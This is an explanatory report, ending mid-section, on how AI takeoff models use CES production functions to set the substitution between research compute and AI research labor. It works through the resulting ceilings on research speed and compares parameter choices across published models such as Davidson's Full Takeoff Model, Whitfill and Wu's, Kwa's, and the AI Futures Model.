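# How AI takeoff models set the substitution between compute and research labor, and whether they let it change over time

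## What a takeoff model is and how substitution enters it

An AI takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Takeoff is the transition from AI that does part of AI research, or part of other cognitive work, to AI far more capable than humans. Its speed is measured as the calendar time between two milestones that the modeler chooses in advance. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Nick Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* uses the interval from human-level AI to superintelligence. Published takeoff speeds are often not comparable because they use different milestones.

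Davidson's calculation essentially divides a distance, the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI, by the speed at which effective compute grows. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency, written S, is how much capability a unit of computing power yields relative to some base year. Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000. In the full model, covering it took about 12 years with human investment alone, and about 5 years when AI took over a growing share of the work.

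That model let chips, spending and software all improve together. Much of the later work examines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning that AI progress accelerates through better software while the hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts as software a model's architecture, training algorithm, data, fine-tuning and prompting, and the surrounding code that lets it use tools. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the improvement in software between 2019 and 2026 at 700-fold, measured by the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

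### The loop and its two inputs

These models describe a feedback loop in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter and faster ones, and their research improves the software further. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their simulation at the point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is a 900-fold increase in the thinking available for research. The model then computes how long each successive doubling of software takes. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

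A weak version of the loop is already running. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They roughly estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, has raised research productivity by around 9% since coding agents arrived. For the loop to keep accelerating without more hardware or people, they estimate that each point would need to raise productivity by about 15%. They add that the gain per point has been rising.

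Research takes two inputs, cognitive labor and research compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking, coding and planning, whether people or AIs do it. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, as opposed to training the main model or running the AI workers. In a software intelligence explosion, cognitive labor multiplies with each round of AI improvement while research compute stays fixed.

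Machine learning researchers mostly find out what works by running experiments, which takes chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the sceptic's argument that a lab can optimize its use of compute for a while, but past some point, adding more AIs to code experiments hardly helps. And since each new idea tends to need more experiments than the last, a lab that has already made its experiments as efficient as it can will slow down.

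The reply is that labor can replace some of the experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes how researchers can put more thought into designing each experiment, choosing which ones to run (a skill they call research taste), and working out at small scale what would otherwise need a big run. The sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that an idea must eventually be tested in a near-frontier experiment, one whose size is a set fraction of the largest current training run. Both sides are describing something real, so a modeler needs a number for how far extra labor makes up for missing compute.

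### The CES function

Economists measure how readily compute and labor substitute for each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a lab buys the mix of labor and compute that gets its research done at the lowest cost. If the price of compute relative to labor falls by 1%, σ is the percentage by which the lab's ratio of compute to labor rises. The ratio rises by 0.5% if σ is 0.5 and by 3% if σ is 3. If σ is 0, the ratio does not change. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of left and right shoes, which people buy in equal numbers whatever happens to the price of left shoes.

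A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") combines two inputs in such a way that σ is the same at every mix of them. Economists built it for factories and whole economies, with capital and labor as the inputs. In AI research it reads

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is research compute, L is cognitive labor, and Y is the research effort they produce together at a given moment. The compute weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The substitution parameter ρ carries the elasticity, through the conversion σ = 1/(1−ρ). So ρ = −1 means σ = 0.5, and ρ = 0.5 means σ = 2. The literature on AI switches freely between the two symbols, which is a nuisance, since a value like 0.5 means opposite things in each.

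There are three cases:

- **Complements (ρ below 0, σ below 1).** Each input needs the other. Piling up labor with compute fixed helps less and less, and output never passes a certain level.
- **Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0, σ = 1).** The formula above would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches 0 it settles into Y = K^α · L^(1−α). Doubling labor now multiplies output by the same factor every time, 2^(1−α), with no upper limit.
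- **Substitutes (ρ above 0, σ above 1).** Labor can replace compute outright, and when labor is very abundant output grows nearly in proportion to it. Taken literally, this case lets research proceed with no experiments at all.

### The ceiling, with a worked example

The level that output cannot pass in the first case is the ceiling: the highest research speed that unlimited labor can reach with compute fixed. It takes one step to derive. Set K = 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks toward zero as labor grows. The whole labor term vanishes, and what remains is

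ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and one unit of compute (K = 1), the ceiling is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32. The ceiling is proportional to K, so twice the chips gives twice the ceiling. When ρ is zero or positive, the labor term never vanishes, so there is no ceiling.

Suppose a lab with K = 1 and α = 0.5 raises its labor from 1 to 1,000. Its output before the increase is 1 for any value of ρ. The table shows its output after the increase, and after labor rises another thousandfold to 1,000,000.

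| ρ | σ | Output, labor × 1,000 | Output, labor × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

At ρ = −0.4, the first thousandfold increase in labor brings the lab to 86% of its output ceiling, and the next one adds very little. At ρ = −0.1, the ceiling is much further off, but complementarity still reduces output long before the lab gets near it. With a thousand times the labor, the lab produces 17.6 times the output, a little over half of what it would produce under Cobb-Douglas.

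The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ. Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, and few economic estimates are precise enough to distinguish a σ of 0.83 from one of 0.91. Published models use values of σ on both sides of this divide.

The compute weight, α, deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Forethought calls α less important for its purposes and fixes it at 0.5 throughout. But with ρ held at −0.2, the ceiling is about 412 when α = 0.3 and about 6 when α = 0.7. Choosing α for convenience can therefore change the result substantially, however carefully a modeler argues for ρ.

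The meaning of α depends on the normalization point, the input mix at which the modeler anchors the function so that changing ρ leaves output there unchanged. In the example, this point is K = 1 and L = 1, which can represent a lab's present compute and staff, with Y = 1 as its present research speed. α equals compute's share of a cost-minimizing lab's research budget at that point, and generally only there. Without an explicit anchor, the "share" depends on the units used to measure the inputs. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) illustrates this with a goldsmith who spends equal sums on gold and labor. At ρ = −0.5, the "share" of gold is 10/11 if the gold is weighed in grams and 1/101 if it is weighed in tonnes. Compute's "share" would likewise change if a modeler switched from measuring compute in chips to measuring it in operations per second.

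### From research effort to progress

The CES function gives research effort at one moment. To get a takeoff out of it, a model needs a second equation that turns effort into better software over time. Economists call it an idea production equation, and the versions in takeoff models descend from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In its plainest form, leaving out a constant that sets the units,

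S' = S^(1−β) · Y

where S' is the rate at which software efficiency is rising. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, Y/S^β, and this makes the role of β easier to see. It measures how much harder ideas get to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of software raises the effort needed to sustain the same percentage growth by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. The reason for expecting a positive β is that a lab can find each idea only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists some easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicate text from training data scraped from the web. Many published versions also raise Y to a power λ of at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The calculations below set λ to 1.

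Closing the feedback loop also requires assuming that, once AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips, labor grows in proportion to software, so 1% better software means 1% more labor. Under Cobb-Douglas, that extra labor always adds (1−α)% to Y. If compute and labor are complements, it adds less and less as labor outgrows compute, approaching zero. If they are substitutes, it adds more and more, approaching 1%. The same 1% improvement in software also makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. Progress speeds up as long as the percentage added to Y exceeds β%.

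Whitfill and Wu derive their conditions for explosive growth in software from this comparison. If compute and labor are substitutes, β must be below 1, and in the Cobb-Douglas case it must be below 1−α. If they are complements, β must be below 0, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as the field advances, and human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, which seems right.

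Suppose α = 0.5 and, purely for illustration, β = 0.3. Under Cobb-Douglas, each doubling of software takes 13% less time than the one before. These times add up to a finite total, so in the model software becomes infinite after about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. With ρ = −0.2 instead, growth accelerates until software has improved about 69-fold, peaks at 1.5 times its starting rate, and then slows. A 69-fold improvement is still a great deal of progress, so a model with complements can rule out an explosion in the long run without implying that nothing dramatic happens.

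The CES part of such a model describes only how well a given month's labor and compute combine. β and the feedback enter through the idea production equation and the link from software back to labor. The CES ceiling on research effort does not limit how good software can become. If effort stayed at its ceiling forever, software would keep improving under the second equation, but by a smaller percentage each year. Davidson and Houlden, who use the Cobb-Douglas case, impose a separate limit on software because nothing in their two equations would otherwise stop its improvement. A ceiling of 32 means 32 times today's pace of progress only while software is at today's level, because the same maximum effort produces slower growth as ideas get harder to find.

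A single fixed ρ also leaves out the time it takes to change how research is done. The short-run elasticity describes substitution while research methods stay the same, so that additional researchers run the same kinds of experiment. The long-run elasticity describes substitution after people or AIs have redesigned the methods for the new mix of inputs. In *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, León-Ledesma and Satchi (2018) studied firms that use capital and labor and pay a cost to change their technology. They found that the long-run elasticity is always higher than the short-run one. If AI research behaves likewise, an abundance of AI researchers could raise σ by reorganizing the work around scarce compute, and a value of σ that was right for the first month of a takeoff would be too low for later months.

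## Choosing what to count as compute and as labor

The sign of ρ can depend on how a modeler measures compute and labor. Whitfill and Wu fitted a CES function to data on compute, staff and prices at four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute in raw operations, they estimated σ at about 2.6, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. Using near-frontier experiments as the measure for the same labs and years, they estimated σ at about −0.1, which is not statistically different from zero and makes the two perfect complements.

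Choosing whether to count compute as operations or experiments is a deeper problem than choosing units. A change of units only multiplies compute by a constant, which adjusting α can offset. But the number of experiments per operation changes as software improves and training runs grow, so no fixed α can offset a switch from operations to experiments.

### Three ways to count compute

Suppose a lab has 300 units of compute for its main training run and 100 for research. (Whitfill and Wu use the same ratio, from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.) Research compute is 100 when measured in raw operations. If a useful experiment takes 1% of the main run, or 3 units, the lab can run about 33 experiments.

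Now software becomes twice as efficient while the chips stay the same, so raw research compute is still 100 units. An experiment that reaches the same capability as before takes 1.5 units, so the lab can run 67 of those. But its next main run, on the same 300 units, will also be more capable, and an experiment at 1% of that run's size still takes 3 units. The lab can therefore run 33 near-frontier experiments, as before. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic gains cancel here, because they improve research compute and training compute by the same factor.

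| What counts as compute | Past decade | Software explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Raw operations | Rose enormously | Stays fixed |
| Experiments at a fixed capability | Rose even more | Rises with software efficiency |
| Near-frontier experiments | Disputed | Stays fixed, unless smaller experiments become informative |

In the feedback loop, labor grows in proportion to software efficiency, S. If compute means experiments at a fixed capability, it also grows in proportion to S. When S doubles, both inputs double, so research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity of substitution set by ρ. There is no ceiling, and progress accelerates as long as β is below 1.

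In the Cobb-Douglas case, counting compute as S·K instead of K doesn't change the predicted acceleration once β is refit. The switch multiplies research effort by S^α, so the modeler must raise β by exactly α to fit the same history of progress. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the new β is 0.8, which is as far below 1 as 0.3 is below 0.5. Each doubling of software still takes 13% less time than the last. A modeler who switches definitions without refitting β can get an explosion from the change in definition alone.

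With complements, the definitions really do disagree. Raw compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and efficiency-adjusted compute removes it.

### Do only near-frontier experiments count?

Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that research needs experiments, and needs compute only to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given capability with the same compute. On this view, no essential input stays fixed during a software explosion, contrary to what the sceptic assumed.

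The arithmetic is right for gains in training efficiency, but S also covers other gains. Better tools around a model raise S without reducing the compute needed to test a new architecture. Some questions are also about size itself, such as whether a method that works in a small run still works in a huge one. So the number of useful experiments probably rises with S, but by less than Davidson's one-for-one increase.

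OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI, provides a little direct evidence from inside a lab. It found that experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year to a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. The higher count could also come from many small runs, which the sceptic would discount.

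The sceptic's reply is that only near-frontier experiments matter, and better algorithms don't make those any more plentiful. Davidson doubts that labs need them, since researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of a lab's compute. Whitfill and Wu have a symbol for this. They write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

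where x is the gain from extrapolation. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its main one, x is 1,000. A constant x, however large, changes neither their estimate of σ nor their conditions for an explosion. What matters is whether x rises during the takeoff. If AI researchers get steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, E grows on fixed chips, and in a model this acts much like a rising elasticity.

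Davidson also argues that the sceptic's reply is inconsistent with past algorithmic progress. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson says it did not.

The world's compute supply is a questionable measure of how many near-frontier experiments can be run, because individual labs run them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. The number of near-frontier experiments such a lab can run falls more slowly than the world figure suggests, and may not fall at all. Whitfill and Wu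 had only one ratio of research to training compute, so they assumed it held for every lab in every year. They warn that their near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if it did not.

Even if near-frontier experiments did fall, whether that refutes the sceptic depends on how much research labor grew over the same period. In an example with invented but not absurd numbers, near-frontier experiments drop to a quarter of their starting level over a decade, research labor grows 30-fold, and ρ is −0.4. If α was 0.5 at the start, research effort ends the decade almost exactly where it began. If ideas get harder to find, that isn't enough to keep up the pace of progress. With β = 0.3, holding the pace through the 700-fold software improvement that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for 2019 to 2026 takes about seven times the effort, so progress should have slowed badly, as Davidson says.

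But Whitfill and Wu's data show that wages were a falling share of research costs, so compute's share was smaller at the start. With α = 0.1, the same history raises research effort 9.6-fold, more than enough to maintain the pace. From that point on, with experiments fixed, unlimited labor could raise effort only about another eightfold. The past decade is therefore evidence against near-frontier experiments having been a tight bottleneck all along, but it is quite compatible with their becoming one once labor is abundant, which is the case that matters for a takeoff model.

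### More workers, faster workers, better workers

Labor needs the same care, because a thousand AIs working side by side can't do in one day what a single researcher does in a thousand days. Some work has to wait for the results of other work. A modeler can allow for this by raising the number of parallel workers to a power below 1 before putting it into the CES function. If the power is 0.5, 100 workers count as 10. This penalty applies only to labor, while the λ in the idea production equation also shrinks the contribution of compute.

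The penalty makes thinking speed matter more than the number of copies. Davidson and Houlden started from 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labor. The table compares this with two other ways of reaching 900. All three cases apply a power of 0.5 to the number of copies, with α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and compute fixed.

| Per human researcher replaced | Labor after the penalty | Research effort |
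|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 30 | 4.1 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 164 | 6.9 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 900 | 10.2 |

The ceiling is 32 in every row, and the penalty only delays the approach to it. The bottom row is also a generous estimate, since a very fast thinker still has to wait three weeks for a training run to finish.

Skill is harder to include in a measure of labor. Economists estimate σ by comparing more workers with fewer, and Forethought's note objects that these estimates carry no information about smarter or faster workers. It cites a survey in which the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

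Eight guesses are thin evidence. If the number is right, though, then with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, better researchers would achieve more than an unlimited number of ordinary ones, because the gain from adding ordinary researchers has a ceiling of 5.7. With ρ = −0.2, better researchers would achieve as much as about 100 times as many ordinary ones. This would mean that either ρ is close to zero or an increase in skill is not equivalent to a larger L.

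The second reading seems more natural. A researcher with good taste gets more out of each experiment, which is different from supplying more hours. A model can capture this by putting skill outside the brackets of the CES function, where it multiplies all of Y. The ceiling then rises with skill, whatever the value of ρ. Where skill enters the function may matter more to the predicted takeoff than the value of ρ, and it is easy to miss in a list of parameters.

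### Workers and experiments share the same chips

AI workers run on chips, and a lab could use many of those chips for experiments instead. Whitfill and Wu write the number of AI workers as S · K_inf / c, where S is the level of software, K_inf is the compute that runs the workers, and c is the compute that one worker needs at the starting level of software. Better software gives more workers per chip, but the lab still has to divide its chips between AI workers and experiments.

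The compute that runs AI workers is no longer a trivial expense. By OpenAI's figures, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, valued at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day by October, which comes to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. The growth is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. List prices overstate what it costs OpenAI to provide the compute, but if the company could have sold the same capacity, they are about equal to the revenue it gives up.

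The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds, from the November report, that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Setting L at 6.7 on that basis would be a mistake, because runtime includes work that people throw away. Having AIs also changes what work a company does, as a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out about similar measures.

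Chips seem to move between uses fairly easily. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. This compute moved between models, not between workers and experiments, but the shift supports treating a lab's compute as one pool.

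The best way to divide the pool depends on σ. If f is the share of research chips that runs AI workers, and one chip supplies one unit of labor at the start (S = 1), research effort is greatest when

f / (1 − f) = ((1 − α)/α)^σ · S^(σ−1)

With α = 0.5, the lab starts by running AI workers on half of its research chips. If software then improves a thousandfold, the best share of chips for workers depends on ρ. It falls to 12% if ρ = −0.4, because AI labor has become abundant while experiments are scarce, and to 24% if ρ = −0.2. It stays at 50% under Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) and rises to 99.9% if ρ = 0.5.

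Moving chips from workers to experiments eases the compute bottleneck. At ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold gain in labor raises research effort to 4.9 times its starting level if the split stays fixed, while a thousandfold gain in software raises it to 7.2 times if the lab moves chips to experiments. A lab that began with half its chips on experiments can at most double that number, which would double the ceiling on research effort. A model that fixes the split will therefore overstate how soon compute binds, though by no more than a factor of two in this example.

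OpenAI's use of agents has soared as they have become better and cheaper, but this does not show that σ is above 1, because the agents are mostly taking over work that people did or would have done with more time. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That measures how human labor trades against AI labor, not how either trades against experiments.

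### Between tasks, and between labor and compute

Writers on takeoff often conflate two elasticities. The task-level elasticity measures how well more of one research task makes up for less of another, for example when AI does the coding and people still choose the experiments. The input-level elasticity measures how well total labor, human and AI together, makes up for missing compute.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, which is easy to mistake for the elasticity between capital and labor. In the model, a machine can fully replace a person at any given task, but the tasks are complements, so output is held back by the "weak links", the tasks that slowly improving humans still do. The elasticity between capital and labor is also 0.5 only if the set of automated tasks is fixed. It is higher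 when firms can respond to prices by automating more tasks.

If a modeler borrows Jones and Tonetti's 0.5 as the elasticity between labor and compute in AI research, then ρ = −1. With α = 0.5 and compute held fixed, the ceiling is 2, so no amount of AI labor could more than double the pace of research. Jones and Tonetti's work doesn't support that limit, because their 0.5 is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

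The same error can enter through data. In a simple example, a lab's labor consists of two equally important tasks, coding and choosing experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, so total labor is their harmonic mean. Between labor and compute, ρ is −0.2 and α is 0.5, and compute is fixed at 1.

| What AI does | Total labor | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 |
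| Multiplies coding by 1,000, while people choose the experiments | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Multiplies both tasks by 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.4 |

At the stage in the middle row, the lab does a thousand times as much coding but only 1.4 times as much research, because people still have to choose the experiments. Compute contributes very little to the shortfall. An observer who counts coding as labor and attributes the shortfall to compute would fit a ρ of about −2, which implies a ceiling of 1.4, and would forecast that full automation adds nothing more. Full automation actually raises research effort to 10.4.

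Whitfill and Wu add human researchers and AI workers together to get total labor, so in their model an AI can replace a human researcher perfectly. But σ between labor and compute can still take any value, including zero, so perfect substitution between AI and human researchers doesn't imply that AI labor can replace compute.

Real labs in 2026 look more like the middle row than the bottom one. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. It expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and it names compute separately as "another gating factor" that may matter more later. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up at 1.6 times for serial engineering work and about 1.15 times for AI progress overall. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an evaluation group, found Anthropic's scores on benchmarks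 of well-specified tasks rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past, and thought AI assistance was the likely cause of most of the speed-up. Both the 1.15 and the 1.9 figures combine the slowdown from tasks that people still do with the slowdown from scarce compute, so neither can be used to estimate ρ between labor and compute.

The task-level elasticity still matters under full automation, unless AI improves at every task equally. In the two-task example, AIs that multiply coding by a million but experiment selection by only ten give a lab 20 times the labor it started with.

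## The forms and values that published models use

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) includes both elasticities, one between tasks and one between thinking and physical inputs. Its best-documented value is ρ = −0.5, for substitution between tasks. Later models differ in which of the two elasticities they include and whether research effort has a ceiling.

### The Full Takeoff Model

The model's official overview, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, lists three core CES functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each takes capital, human labor, effective compute and a level of automation, which is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. Effective compute represents the AI workforce, since more of it means more AI labor on every automated task.

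The *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full account of the model, begins with a simpler Cobb-Douglas version. For hardware research it reads

Y = K^α · L^((1−α)(1−f)) · C^((1−α)f)

where K is physical capital such as test equipment, L is human labor, C is the effective compute that runs AI workers, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. When f is 0, the exponent on C is 0 and people do all the thinking. When f is 1, AI does all of it. Davidson sets α at 0.3, using data that put labor's share of R&D costs at about 65% and possibly as high as 90%. The data cover R&D in general, not chip design.

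For software research, the simple version sets α to 0, which leaves Y = L^(1−f) · C^f, with no term for experiments. The simulated model accounts for compute bottlenecks by including experiments. In that model, physical compute for experiments, not effective compute, takes the role that capital has in hardware research.

Leaving experiments out changes whether software progress accelerates, because Davidson's estimate of the returns to software research is only a little above the threshold for acceleration. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of software, which corresponds to β = 0.8. In a Cobb-Douglas model with fixed chips, where α is the weight on capital, software progress accelerates if 1.25 × (1−α) is above 1, which requires α below 0.2. Progress therefore speeds up with α = 0, where the product is 1.25,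 but slows down with α = 0.3, where it is 0.875. Returns to hardware research are far above the threshold. Davidson estimates about 5 doublings of chip performance per dollar for each doubling of spending, so the equivalent product is 3.5 even with α = 0.3.

The CES version brings in ρ = −0.5, or σ = 0.67, between cognitive tasks. Suppose AI has automated a share x of equally important tasks. People move to the tasks that remain, so the human labor on each of those rises by a factor of 1/(1−x). If AI merely keeps pace with people on the tasks it has taken over, total output rises by the same factor. If AI labor on those tasks is unlimited, their terms in the CES function shrink to zero, just as the labor term does in the derivation of the ceiling, and what remains is

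maximum gain = (1/(1−x))^(1−1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. Under Cobb-Douglas, the multiplier has no upper limit.

Complementarity between tasks also limits what extra AI workers can add. Suppose AI has automated half of the tasks and does 1,000 times as much work on each as people do on each of the rest. At ρ = −0.5, another 1% of AI labor raises output by only 0.03%, compared with 0.5% under Cobb-Douglas. So in the model, most of the speed-up comes from automating more tasks, and running more AIs on tasks already automated adds little. In the Cobb-Douglas version, once AI has automated about 25% of the tasks, it adds more to the growth of software research than new staff do. Davidson guesses that about 35% is more realistic, partly because of bottlenecks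 between tasks.

All of this describes research limited by tasks that only people can do. Once AI can do every cognitive task, research is still limited by capital, or by experiments in the case of software. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional capital would raise GDP about 6-fold and the pace of hardware research about 100-fold. With capital weights of 0.5 for the economy and 0.3 for hardware research, the ceiling formula then gives a ρ of about −0.39 for the economy and −0.26 for hardware research. (The longer report has GDP rising only about 4-fold, which does correspond to −0.5.) The ρ of −0.5 used between tasks therefore does not carry over to hardware research, where it would put the ceiling at 11 instead of 100.

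For software research, the summary gives no such ceiling and no ρ between thinking and experiments. Anyone reusing that part of the model can take the setting from its online playground, where Davidson lists the preferred inputs and explains them.

Davidson uses a thought experiment to justify treating research as less dependent on physical inputs than the economy is. Billions of uploaded copies of the smartest minds, running at 100 times human speed, could accelerate R&D a lot, but they could do much less to supply people with more goods and services if technology stayed fixed. This argument is about R&D in general, and it is weaker for a field in which researchers learn mostly by running experiments on scarce chips.

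Every ρ stays fixed during a simulation, though Davidson ran the model 10,000 times and drew new parameter values for each run. The value of f does change during a run, as does the share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers. That share climbs quickly to a cap of about 20% once investors and governments recognize AI's potential.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy from Epoch AI, also lets users set how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other. This parameter determines how well AI replaces people at work, not how well research labor replaces compute. Research enters through the returns to R&D investment, which users can also adjust. Those returns measure how much progress a dollar buys, whether it is spent on researchers or chips. *GATE* makes it costly to expand the stock of compute quickly, which affects how fast compute grows but not how well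 labor can make up for a shortage of it. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and *GATE* doesn't support any particular σ between research labor and compute.

### Models without a ceiling

Forethought's first 2025 paper on the software intelligence explosion and the simulation Davidson and Houlden published that August both assume ρ = 0. Compute still limits research in both models. With chips fixed, K^α is constant, and research effort grows only as labor to the power 1 − α. The 900-fold increase in cognitive labor at the start of Davidson and Houlden's scenario therefore raises research effort 30-fold if α is 0.5 and 7.7-fold if α is 0.7.

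In both, fixed compute weakens the feedback by the same amount throughout, whereas the sceptics think that compute hardly matters at first and matters a great deal once AI researchers are plentiful. A Cobb-Douglas model can't reproduce that pattern, whatever the value of α.

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that modelers should look beyond CES altogether, because a CES function leaves out the feedback from past discoveries to later research. The post starts instead from Jones's equation for idea production. In notation close to that used so far, its version is

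S' = S^(1−β) · (S^a · K)^p · (S^b · L)^q

The exponents p and q set how much compute and researcher hours contribute. The exponent a measures how much software improvements increase the work a given amount of compute can do, and b measures how much they improve AI researchers. With K and L fixed, progress accelerates if ap + bq is above β. Splitting the feedback into a and b is useful because in most other models, 1% better software is assumed to mean 1% more labor. According to the post, b is probably the most important unknown, and nobody can measure it yet.

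The post notes that a modeler can also put a CES function inside the idea production equation, as Whitfill and Wu do. Its own equation instead multiplies a power of compute by a power of labor, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, so it has no ceiling on research effort. If ρ is negative, q shrinks toward zero as labor outgrows compute, and a model that passes the test at the start can fail it later. The post quotes the economist Peter Pedroni as agreeing that CES is not appropriate here, but does not give Pedroni's reasons. All the exponents in the equation are constant, although the post predicts that one of the returns will fall as software approaches the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do.

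Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a takeoff model with only eight parameters in February 2026. It also uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which others dispute, but with a low labor share of 0.12 to 0.35, or a compute weight α of 0.65 to 0.88 in this report's notation. If the two exponents add up to 1, a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by 2.3 to 11.2.

Choosing ρ = 0, which gives Cobb-Douglas, does not by itself make a model predict a fast takeoff. Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling, but the gains above are small. A CES function with ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5 has a ceiling of 32, yet for the same increase in labor it gives 10.4, close to the top of Kwa's range of gains. Even ρ = −0.4, the sceptics' value, gives 4.9, about twice the bottom of that range. Cobb-Douglas eventually gives a larger increase, but at a labor share of 0.12 the lab would need about two million times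 its starting labor to exceed the sceptics' ceiling of 5.7. Software on fixed chips also accelerates only if β is below the labor share, so with β = 0.3 it accelerates only for labor shares at the top of Kwa's range.

Kwa's range for the labor share, 0.12 to 0.35, is below the 41% implied by a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu's data show wages falling as a share of research costs, so a lower figure for later years is plausible. But that trend is hard to reconcile with the Cobb-Douglas form, because a cost-minimizing lab with σ = 1 would keep spending the same share on labor however cheap compute became.

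### Models with a ceiling

Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks quotes a sceptical argument that uses ρ = −0.4. The sceptics admit they know of no good estimate for AI research. They take the value from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between capital and labor was 0.7. They argue that with a value like that, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

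A calculation supports their account of when acceleration ends. If α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and labor grows in proportion to software, the growth rate peaks at 1.23 times its starting level, after software has improved 8.3-fold. Forethought expresses the same value of ρ as a maximum speed of about six times today's, and argues that the true value of ρ is closer to zero.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also has a ceiling, but it divides the work of research differently. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its model predicts when AI will fully automate coding, and when AI will then become much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It calculates research effort in four steps:

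1. **Coding labor.** Human and AI labor add together on each coding task. A CES function with ρ = −2 then combines the tasks into a single quantity, L.
2. **Parallel work.** The model raises L to the power 0.5, as a penalty for working in parallel.
3. **Experiment throughput.** A second CES function combines the result with experiment compute, K, which the model raises to the power 0.65.
4. **Research taste.** The model multiplies throughput by T, the quality of the company's choices about what to try.

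Written out, the third step is

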